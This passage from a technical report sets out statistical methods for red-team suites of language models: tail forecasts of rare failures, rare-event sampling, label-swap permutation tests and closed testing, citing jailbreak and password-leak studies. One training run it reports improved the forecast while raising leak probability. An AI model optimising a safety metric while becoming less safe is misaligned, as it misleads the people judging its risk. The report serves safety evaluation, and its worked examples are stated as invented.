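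*ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe language models' errors are, shows another way such a choice can affect conclusions. It fitted a tail slope to each model's errors and excluded models with too few errors in the tail. Raising the minimum from 30 to 200 cut the number of models from 21 to 9 and strengthened the correlation between model scale and slope from −0.56 to −0.93. The paper attributes the stronger correlation to better-supported fits among the remaining models, but with so few left, it could also reflect which models dropped out.

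### Bias from ranks and from missing kinds of prompt

The ten-score line overestimates more often than it underestimates, and Schwarzer and Niekum trace much of this to the rarities it assigns to scores. It assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a rarity of one in 1,001, but that score's actual rarity varies from sample to sample and averages about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The tenth highest score has almost no such error, with an assigned rarity of one in 100 and an average of one in 105. The top scores therefore appear more common than they are, which makes scores seem to climb too quickly with n. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that with k = 10 this bias is upward for every deployment size they consider. Other formulas for the assigned rarity remove the bias but leave the random error.

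Curvature in the tail also biases the forecast. The forecast is too high if the tail falls off faster than a straight line, as with normal scores, and too low if it falls off more slowly.

The most serious error occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case, in which the model must keep a password secret and optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 would almost always contain at least one. If the evaluation set contains none, the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts, and no choice of k can correct the error.

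Forecasts from real prompts were also too low for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They took toxic user messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. These results don't contradict the 34% figure from Jones and colleagues, whose requests about each substance were probably much more alike because one model generated them all from one set of instructions.

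In later experiments on the WildChat messages, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to the 50 highest of 250 scores, because using fewer scores gives a large error even when the tail is perfectly straight. They did not repeat Jones and colleagues' experiments with other values of k, so nobody has shown how the original forecasts would change.

The main proposal is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But a more accurate forecast does not necessarily mean a safer model. In one training run without a safeguard against raising the scores, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

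### When the highest scores come from related prompts

Jones and colleagues sampled their requests independently, but a hand-built suite contains families of related prompts. In the suite of 100 families with ten identical copies each, the ten highest scores are all equal, so one can't fit a line through them. Hill's estimator still gives a number, but its standard error is 100% of the true value instead of 32%, because the ten copies provide only one independent gap between scores.

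Most theory on dependent extremes concerns time series. *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (2007) reviews proofs that Hill's estimator remains approximately normal in large samples when observations far apart in time are nearly independent. *The tail empirical process for some long memory sequences* (2010) proves that, for certain series in which dependence fades very slowly, the estimator has the same limiting variance as for independent data. These results assume that k grows without limit, and prompts have no natural order in time, so the theorems give little reason to trust the estimator on the top ten scores of a suite with large families.

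A method from hydrology may transfer better. When extreme values arrive in clusters, such as several days of rain from one storm, analysts traditionally keep only the highest value in each cluster. A tester could likewise keep only the highest-scoring prompt in each family and set m to the number of families. The forecast would then be for the highest score among n new families, not n new prompts.

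### Sampling rare failures directly

Extrapolation relies on the tail keeping its shape beyond the data. Several methods from 2026 instead deliberately generate rare failures more often than they would normally occur, then correct the estimate for the higher rate. These methods estimate different probabilities, because some vary the prompt and others vary the answer to one prompt.

Eshra and colleagues vary the prompt. Their method, RARETRAP, divides a very rare event into a series of moderately rare ones:

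1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random, run the model on each and score the severity of the answers.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe answers. The lowest score among them becomes a threshold that about 10% of prompts exceed.
3. Change the kept prompts in small random steps, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the next threshold would reach the target severity, then count the share of the current prompts that reach the target.

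The estimated probability is the product of the shares:

$$\hat p=0.1^{\,j}\times\frac{\text{prompts that reach the target}}{1{,}000}$$

where j is the number of thresholds used. For answers by the model Qwen3-14B that consist almost entirely of repetition, RARETRAP used three thresholds, and 41% of the last 1,000 prompts reached the target. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.41, or 0.041%, from 3,700 model answers. Ordinary sampling would typically find only one or two such answers among 3,700. If the prompts at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate. It is larger in practice because the small steps produce similar prompts.

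RARETRAP always keeps the top tenth. That would be a poor rule for extrapolation, but it does less harm here because each stage collects new data beyond the last threshold. The search can still miss a kind of failure if no kept prompt comes close to it.

The estimates apply to an artificial set of prompts. RARETRAP turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second language model, the surrogate. With the same surrogate, the estimated chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which does not always give such long answers in ordinary use. For GPT-OSS-20B, changing the surrogate lowered the estimate from 30.5% to 1.8%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a standard way to compare models, not as failure rates in deployment. Their method needs only the model's answers, so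 they could also test two commercial models. They estimated the chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens at 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort and 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting.

In four settings where RARETRAP could be checked against ordinary sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval. The RARETRAP paper makes no claim about the method's accuracy for much rarer events. It also warns that tied scores can bias the estimates, which would also be a problem for failure counts from a red-team suite.

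Importance sampling, the method by which Angell and colleagues reweight answers from an altered model, keeps the prompt fixed. From N such answers, it estimates the chance that one answer by the original model is harmful:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here h is 1 if the judge marks answer xᵢ as harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the altered model gives 50 times as often as the original counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The method can estimate a probability of about 0.01% from 500 answers, whereas ordinary sampling would have a 5% chance of finding any harmful answers among that many. The estimate becomes unreliable if the original model produces kinds of harmful answer that the altered one rarely gives, because a single such answer has a very large weight. Judge errors also affect the estimate, and the altered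 model may produce more of the answers that the judge misreads.

These estimates could supply the scores for the line of Jones and colleagues, including scores for prompts that ordinary sampling would leave at zero failures. Angell and colleagues themselves made a forecast without fitting a tail. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

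$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

A test of the formula used 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings each, randomly assigning 30% of the 7,725 prompts to evaluation and the rest to deployment, and found good agreement. But the split put rewordings of the same request on both sides, so the deployment prompts were not really new. The formula also gives zero for any τ above the highest evaluation score, where a developer would most want a forecast.

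Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also keep the prompt fixed. They repeatedly cut an answer at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest, favouring changes that make the answer more unusual. They then correct their estimates for that preference. They tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, for example by estimating how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They suggest combining such estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues.

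Parulekar and Liu (2026) study much rarer events in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They estimate the chance that a random input makes one particular token the model's most likely next output, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Like RARETRAP, their method works in stages, but it searches over the model's internal activations instead of prompts. It assumes an approximate distribution for these activations, and any mismatch with the real distribution biases the estimate. They tested the method only on very small models, with one to four layers.

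| Method | What varies | Event | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-score line (Jones and colleagues) | prompts from one generator | highest elicitation probability among n prompts | output probabilities or many answers per prompt |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | artificial prompts based on a surrogate model | very long or repetitive answer | answers only |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | answers to one prompt | harmful answer | model weights |
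| Staged search over activations (Parulekar and Liu) | inputs, through a fitted distribution of activations | a particular next token | internal activations |

Parulekar and Liu also found that the best estimator depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. One common error measure assigns a penalty of q/p − log(q/p) − 1 to an estimate p of a true probability q. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Under that measure, an older method that tends to overestimate could beat their method. When errors in both directions were penalized about equally, their method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. A developer deciding whether to release a model may accept some overestimation to avoid missing a dangerous failure, but for a red-teamer allocating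 a limited budget, errors in either direction are harmful.

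## Building a null distribution for a red-team suite

Further literature searches found no study that uses a truncated combination of p-values to evaluate a language model. The closest is *You've Changed* (2025), which applies Fisher's method, without truncation, to several features of a model's text to detect whether someone has altered the model. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) uses Fisher's and Stouffer's methods to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) does truncate, but its test leaves out the very smallest p-values, which the RTP keeps, because they make its statistic erratic.

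The design below is therefore a proposal that combines the ARTP with methods researchers already use to compare models. Its numerical examples are invented, and nobody has tried it on a real suite.

### Which randomness the null distribution describes

To build a null distribution, the tester first has to decide what changes when someone repeats the test and what stays the same.

In the narrowest case, the tester keeps the prompts, the judge and the checkpoint (the saved weights of one trained model) fixed and samples fresh answers. The failure counts are then independent, however similar the prompts. A shared template may give two prompts the same high failure rate, but an unlucky run on one doesn't make an unlucky run on the other more likely. It is therefore correct to simulate the null distribution with independent answers, even for a suite of hundreds of variants of one template.

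This independence depends on how the tester collects the answers. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, does not remove all the noise. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated greedy runs on fixed prompts and found that only 12% to 58% of responses were identical, because the way requests are grouped on the processor changes rounding errors. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts flipped. *SafeStart* (2026), which studies a way to run models more efficiently, reran seven unaltered models with the prompts in a new order and found that the attack success rate changed by up to 2.75 percentage points. A tester who takes one greedy answer per prompt cannot estimate this noise. Sampling answers over several runs, each in a new random order, provides an estimate and keeps any disturbance within a run from falling on a single family.

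A claim about new prompts needs to treat the prompt, rather than the single answer, as the independent unit. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) applies the distinction to a small safety suite with ten prompts and at least 240 answers to each from every model. It treats the answers to a given prompt as independent. For the overall comparison, it notes that "ten prompts are not 2,460 independent observations" and tests the ten per-prompt differences between the models.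 If the prompts come in families, the tester has to resample whole families rather than single prompts.

Judge errors that affect a whole family need the same treatment if the claim concerns real failures and not just the judge's verdicts.

The widest claims concern training methods. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), a study of an earlier generation of language models, distinguishes these from claims about a single checkpoint. Testing one checkpoint supports conclusions about that checkpoint, but not necessarily about the procedure that produced it, because another run would start from different random weights and see the data in a different order.

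Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much jailbreak failure rates differ between training runs. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models. After correction for sampling noise, the failure rates of two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 across prompts. The correlation was 0.811 for separate runs on the same data, not much above the 0.779 for runs on different data. These models have only a billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment on large ones.

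When Chang and colleagues compared two data sets using one model for each, the ranking was the reverse of the one based on six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. A single model's average failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate for its data set, so the difference between two single models would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. Sampling more answers would not reduce this error. Changing the random seed for fine-tuning can also have a large effect. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

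One training run per method cannot support a claim about the training methods. In a permutation test, there are only two ways to assign the method labels to two runs, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.5. Three runs per method allow 20 assignments and a lowest p-value of 0.05, and four runs per method allow 70 and 0.014. If each pretrained model is trained with both methods, the tester can swap the labels within each pair of runs, but needs at least five pairs for a p-value below 0.05, because four pairs allow only 16 assignments.

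| Claim | What changes in a repetition | What the tester shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| This model fails more often than that one on these prompts | sampled answers | answers within a prompt |
| It fails more often on prompts of these kinds, or after allowing for shared judge errors | prompt families, judge errors | whole families |
| This training method produces models that fail more often | training runs | whole runs |

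### Swapping labels between two models

The simplest design compares a new model with its predecessor on the same prompts. If both models have the same chance of failing on a prompt, whether an answer fails is unrelated to which model produced it. The tester can then shuffle the labels "new" and "predecessor" within each prompt to produce a null draw. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) similarly shuffles answers between two sources to test whether they serve the same model. The paper's alternative is to sample both sides of every null draw from the reference model. For 1,000 prompts, 20 answers per model and 999 draws, that would take about 40 million extra answers, whereas shuffling takes none.

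Suppose each model gives n answers to a prompt, and f of the 2n answers are failures, x of them from the new model. The prompt's p-value is the chance that n answers drawn at random from the 2n would contain at least x failures:

$$p=\sum_{i=x}^{\min(f,n)}\frac{\binom{n}{i}\binom{n}{f-i}}{\binom{2n}{f}}$$

Here is an invented result for 1,000 prompts and 20 answers from each model:

| Number of prompts | Failures by predecessor | Failures by new model | P-value of each |
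|---|---|---|---|
| 936 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |

The new model has 49 failures and its predecessor has 35. The program shuffles the 40 labels within every prompt 999 times. After each shuffle, it recomputes all 1,000 p-values and adds up the logarithms of the k smallest for k = 1, 3 and 10. Finally, it applies the ARTP's ranking steps to the real data and the 999 shuffles together.

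This example is small enough to work out exactly. A test on the total number of failures gives a p-value of about 0.07. The smallest p-value alone gives 0.040, the three smallest give 0.005 and the ten smallest give 0.0019. The adjusted p-value is also 0.0019, because every swap with a p-value of 0.0019 or lower at k = 1 or k = 3 also has one at k = 10. Among 999 swaps, about two should match the real data, so the tester would report a p-value near 0.003. If none did, the tester would report 0.001, the lowest value that 999 swaps can give.

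The 936 prompts on which neither model failed have a p-value of 1 in the observed data and in every swap, so they don't weaken the test. Under a formula that assumes uniform p-values, with L = 1,000, the same ten p-values would look ordinary.

Improvements elsewhere in the suite weaken the test. Suppose the new model had also stopped failing on 100 further prompts, on each of which the predecessor failed six times in 20. The real data would still contain only one prompt with six failures by the new model and none by the predecessor. But each swap would also shuffle the labels on the 100 improved prompts, producing about one such prompt by chance and about eight on which the new model had five of the six failures. The four prompts that got worse would then look unremarkable. The false-alarm rate would stay below its limit, but the test would lose nearly all its power. One remedy is to keep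 only p-values below a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.5, and double them, as described earlier for conservative tests. This requires randomized p-values. The tester should first drop the prompts on which neither model failed, which is valid because shuffling the labels doesn't change the two models' combined number of failures.

Shuffling individual answers assumes that the answers to one prompt are independent of each other. If something could affect all 20 at once, it is safer to exchange the two models' whole sets of 20 answers. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) builds its null distribution this way, randomly flipping the sign of the difference within each pair. This weakens the test considerably when few prompts have many failures. In the example, the four prompts with six failures allow only 16 patterns, so the p-value rises from 0.0019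 to about 0.06. If all four belonged to one family and the tester exchanged whole families, the p-value would be 0.5.

Exchanging families also changes the null hypothesis. If the new model is much worse on half the families and better by the same amount on the other half, shuffling answers would reveal that it is worse on some prompts. Exchanging families might not, because large differences in both directions are consistent with a symmetric null hypothesis.

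Label swapping doesn't correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on the other. Blind human labelling is a practical check. In *SafeStart*, two people labelled 587 responses without knowing which version of the model had produced each one, including those on which the automatic judge had changed its verdict in certain tests. In a similar check by Chang and colleagues, the extra agreement between models from the same pretraining run was 0.203 by the judge's labels but 0.156 by human labels on the same answers.

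The tester must also know which model is answering. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 served something measurably different from the published weights. If the responses come from two providers, or from one provider at two dates, swapping their labels tests for any difference between the services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an inexpensive way to detect a change during an evaluation. The method repeatedly requests a single token in answer to a fixed prompt and runs a permutation test on the token probabilities, where the provider reveals them.

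### Testing against an allowed rate or against the rest of the suite

A new model can match its predecessor and still fail too often. To test against an allowed failure rate, the program replaces the swaps with simulated suites. It draws each prompt's failure count from a binomial distribution with that rate, then repeats the whole ARTP on each simulated suite.

In the example, an allowed rate of 1% permits about 200 failures in 20,000 answers. The new model has 49, so its average is well within the limit, but its worst prompts exceed it. Four prompts have at least four failures in 20 answers. At a rate of 1%, the probability of this is 0.000043 per prompt, so about 0.04 such prompts would be expected in the suite. The predecessor passes easily, with two prompts that have two failures each, against about 17 expected. If the predecessor had failed on the four bad prompts as often as the new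 model, the binomial test would reject for both models and the label swap would show no difference.

The binomial null distribution relies on more assumptions than the swap. It requires the answers to be independent and the baseline to include the judge's false flags, which don't cancel when there is no second model. The swap requires no such estimates, but it can only show how one model compares with another.

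A tester may also want to know whether one part of the suite, such as the prompts about weapons, is worse than the rest. Evangelou and colleagues compared a pathway's genes with other genes in this way, and obtained the null distribution by randomly reassigning genes to the pathway. They chose this comparison because hidden ancestry differences between the people in a study somewhat inflate the test statistics of all genes, and the bias accumulates when a whole pathway is tested against a theoretical null. Similarly, a judge that flags safe answers at the same rate throughout the suite would raise every prompt's score but hardly affect the comparison between one part and the rest.

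In genetics, a pathway with a stronger association than the rest must contain some real association. But a prompt family that fails more often than the rest of a suite can still be within the allowed failure rate. For example, a family that fails 0.5% of the time is within a 1% limit, even if no other prompt ever fails. A comparison within the suite also can't detect when a new model gets equally worse on every prompt.

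Reassigning individual prompts at random produces p-values that are far too small when prompts in the same family score alike. In the earlier suite of 100 families of ten identical copies, five families must be in the top 5%. The chance that ten randomly drawn prompts would all be in the top 5% is about one in ten trillion, so each of those five families would seem extremely significant. The tester has to compare each family with other families of its size. The worst of the 100 families then has a p-value of 0.01, before any correction for selecting it as the worst.

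### Prompts found by searching against one model

Red-teamers often find their prompts by attacking one model until something works. If they reuse the answers that led them to keep a prompt when they compare that model with its successor, the comparison is biased. Suppose both models fail 10% of the time on every candidate prompt. The red-teamers sample 20 answers per prompt from the older model and keep the prompts with at least four failures. On those prompts, the older model's recorded failure rate averages 22% and the new model's averages 10%, so the new model appears to fail about half as often. Sampling fresh answers from both models removes this bias.

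The search also finds prompts on which the attacked model really is unusually weak, and fresh answers don't remove this second bias. Chang and colleagues measured it by choosing each model's worst tenth of prompts on half of its answers and scoring the model on the other half. On those prompts, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed about 7% less often. If the first model failed 40% of the time, an equally safe one would fail about 37% of the time. The bias could be larger for a determined search against one model, which probably finds more specific weaknesses than choosing the worst tenth of a fixed list. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs of models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

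With fresh answers, this second bias leaves the false-alarm rate correct for the prompts in the suite, but it limits what the result shows about other prompts. A suite built by attacking the predecessor favours the new model. If the new model still fails more often, the evidence against it is stronger than the p-value suggests, but if it fails less often, that is weak evidence of progress. A suite built by attacking the new model before release has the opposite bias. The remedy is to attack both models with the same methods and budget, pool the prompts and then sample fresh answers. If the predecessor is no longer available to attack, there is no good remedy, and the conclusion applies only to the prompts in the suite.

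Adding prompts after seeing the results causes a related problem. A tester who notices two failures on a template and writes 50 more variants of it has chosen prompts based on the results, and no swap repeats that choice. The additions should form a second suite with its own fresh answers and its own share of the error rate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, handle a similar problem in prompt tuning, where developers try many instructions on the same questions and report the best score. They freeze the list of candidates when the search ends. They then randomly split a separate pool of questions many times, each time weighting the candidates by their scores on one part and measuring performance on the other.

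If the tester followed a known selection rule, an exact correction exists. Let s(x) be the chance that the rule keeps a prompt whose p-value is x. Sood shows that, for most common tests, the adjusted p-value is

$$p_{\text{adj}}=\frac{\int_0^{p}s(x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 s(x)\,dx}$$

Suppose the tester keeps every prompt with a p-value of at most 0.1 and a random fifth of the others. The denominator is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.02/0.28 ≈ 0.07. Failure counts again need randomized p-values. A tester who added prompts on a hunch can't use this correction, because s(x) is unknown.

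### Testing every release

Developers release new versions often and may run the same suite on each. If nothing has really changed, ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm limit, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared three successive versions of Claude Opus on 141 matched prompts about biological research, with five answers per version, and divided the 5% limit among the three pairwise comparisons. By majority vote, versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts, and version 4.7 refused those and 23 more. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability that all 23 would be toward refusal is about one in eight million, so correcting for three comparisons hardly matters.

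Dividing the error rate requires knowing the number of releases. For an open-ended series, a developer can allow 2.5% for the first release, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving the limit after that, which keeps the total within 5%. From the sixth release on, the limit is below 0.001, so a test with 999 swaps could never reject. Using more swaps would solve this and require only more computing time, but the stricter limits also reduce power. A developer may prefer to keep 5% for each release and state how many tests came before.

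Reusing the predecessor's old answers makes the results of successive tests dependent. If the second version had an unlucky run, it looks worse than the first, and the third then looks better than the second. Generating fresh answers from both models for each test removes this dependence. Correcting for multiple tests does not help detect a slow decline, in which every release is slightly worse than the last and no single step is detectable. Comparing each release with a fixed older model as well as with its predecessor would reveal the decline.

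### Reading a non-significant result

A p-value above 0.05 may only mean that the suite has too few answers. With 20 answers per model, a prompt whose failure count rises from zero to four has a p-value of 0.053, even before correcting for the other prompts. The test would usually miss a single prompt whose failure rate rose from 0% to 20%. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) adds that a non-significant permutation test rules out only a detectable shift in the score the tester chose, not other changes in the model's answers.

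For averages, the remedy is an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a stated margin. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) studied the use of a smaller model to speed up a larger one. It found no significant change in safety for three pairs of models, then tested for equivalence within three percentage points. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed. The other two had an observed difference of exactly zero, but the test's formula failed because the scores were at their ceiling.

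An equivalence test on the average failure rate provides little assurance about the worst prompts. If a model went from never failing to always failing on 29 prompts in a suite of 1,000, the average would rise by less than three percentage points. It is possible to set an upper limit on each prompt's failure rate, but the limits are weak. If all 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts are harmless, the 95% upper limit that holds for all prompts at once is 39%. With 100 harmless answers per prompt, it is 9.4%.

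A statement of the test's power is a more informative addition. To estimate power, the tester plants failures in null draws, for example by raising the failure rate of ten prompts from 1% to 4%, and reports how often the whole procedure rejects the null hypothesis. If the test detects such a change nine times in ten, a non-significant result gives some reassurance about that change, but none about smaller changes or prompts outside the suite.

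### From a rejection to particular prompts

After a significant ARTP result, closed testing (described earlier) can name a prompt only if it rejects the null hypothesis for every group of prompts containing it. In the label-swap example, the obvious candidate is the prompt on which only the new model failed, six times in 20. If the smallest p-value is the test statistic for every group, this prompt can be named, because every group containing it has a p-value no higher than the full suite's 0.040. The prompt with five failures against one has a p-value of 0.091 on its own, so closed testing cannot establish that the new model does worse on it.

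Closed testing with the product of the ten smallest p-values cannot single out either prompt, although that product gave the strongest evidence for the suite as a whole. To single out the six-failure prompt, closed testing must reject every group that contains it, including the group made up of that prompt and the 30 prompts on which only the predecessor failed. In the real data, this group has one small p-value and 30 equal to 1. In nearly every swap, about half of the 30 change to 0.5, which makes the product smaller than in the real data, so the group's p-value is close to 1.

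Mogensen and Markussen note that closed testing allows different tests for groups of different sizes. A tester could use the smallest p-value for small groups and a broader combination for large ones, provided they write that choice into the plan beforehand. Their version of the shortcut described earlier needs at most 499,500 tests to assess every prompt in a suite of 1,000. The program should test the full suite first, because it can't declare any prompt bad unless that test rejects.

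The shortcut requires the p-values to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, so that all groups of the same size share a null distribution and the group with the largest p-values is the hardest to reject. Label swapping and correlated families both violate this condition. Under label swapping, a prompt with one failure between the two models can never have a p-value below 0.5, while one with six can reach 0.010, so two groups of the same size can have quite different null distributions. The shortcut is then no longer safe for products, but a tester can still use the smallest p-value, because with that statistic the full suite always gives the weakest evidence against the leading prompt.

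Binomial counts are exchangeable when every prompt has the same allowed rate and the same number of answers. Tested against the 1% limit, the four worst prompts in the example have p-values of 0.00000003, 0.0000014, 0.000043 and 0.000043. All four stay below 0.05 even after a Bonferroni correction. The tester can therefore name four prompts that exceed the allowed rate, but only one on which the new model is worse than its predecessor.

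When the evidence is too diffuse to identify individual bad prompts, closed testing can still give a lower bound on how many there are. Mogensen and Markussen use a theorem by Goeman and Solari, which computes this bound for a chosen set by subtracting the size of the largest subset that closed testing fails to reject from the size of the set. If the set contains ten prompts and that subset contains two, then at least eight of the ten are bad, with 95% confidence. The bound holds for every possible set at once, so the tester may choose the set after seeing the scores.
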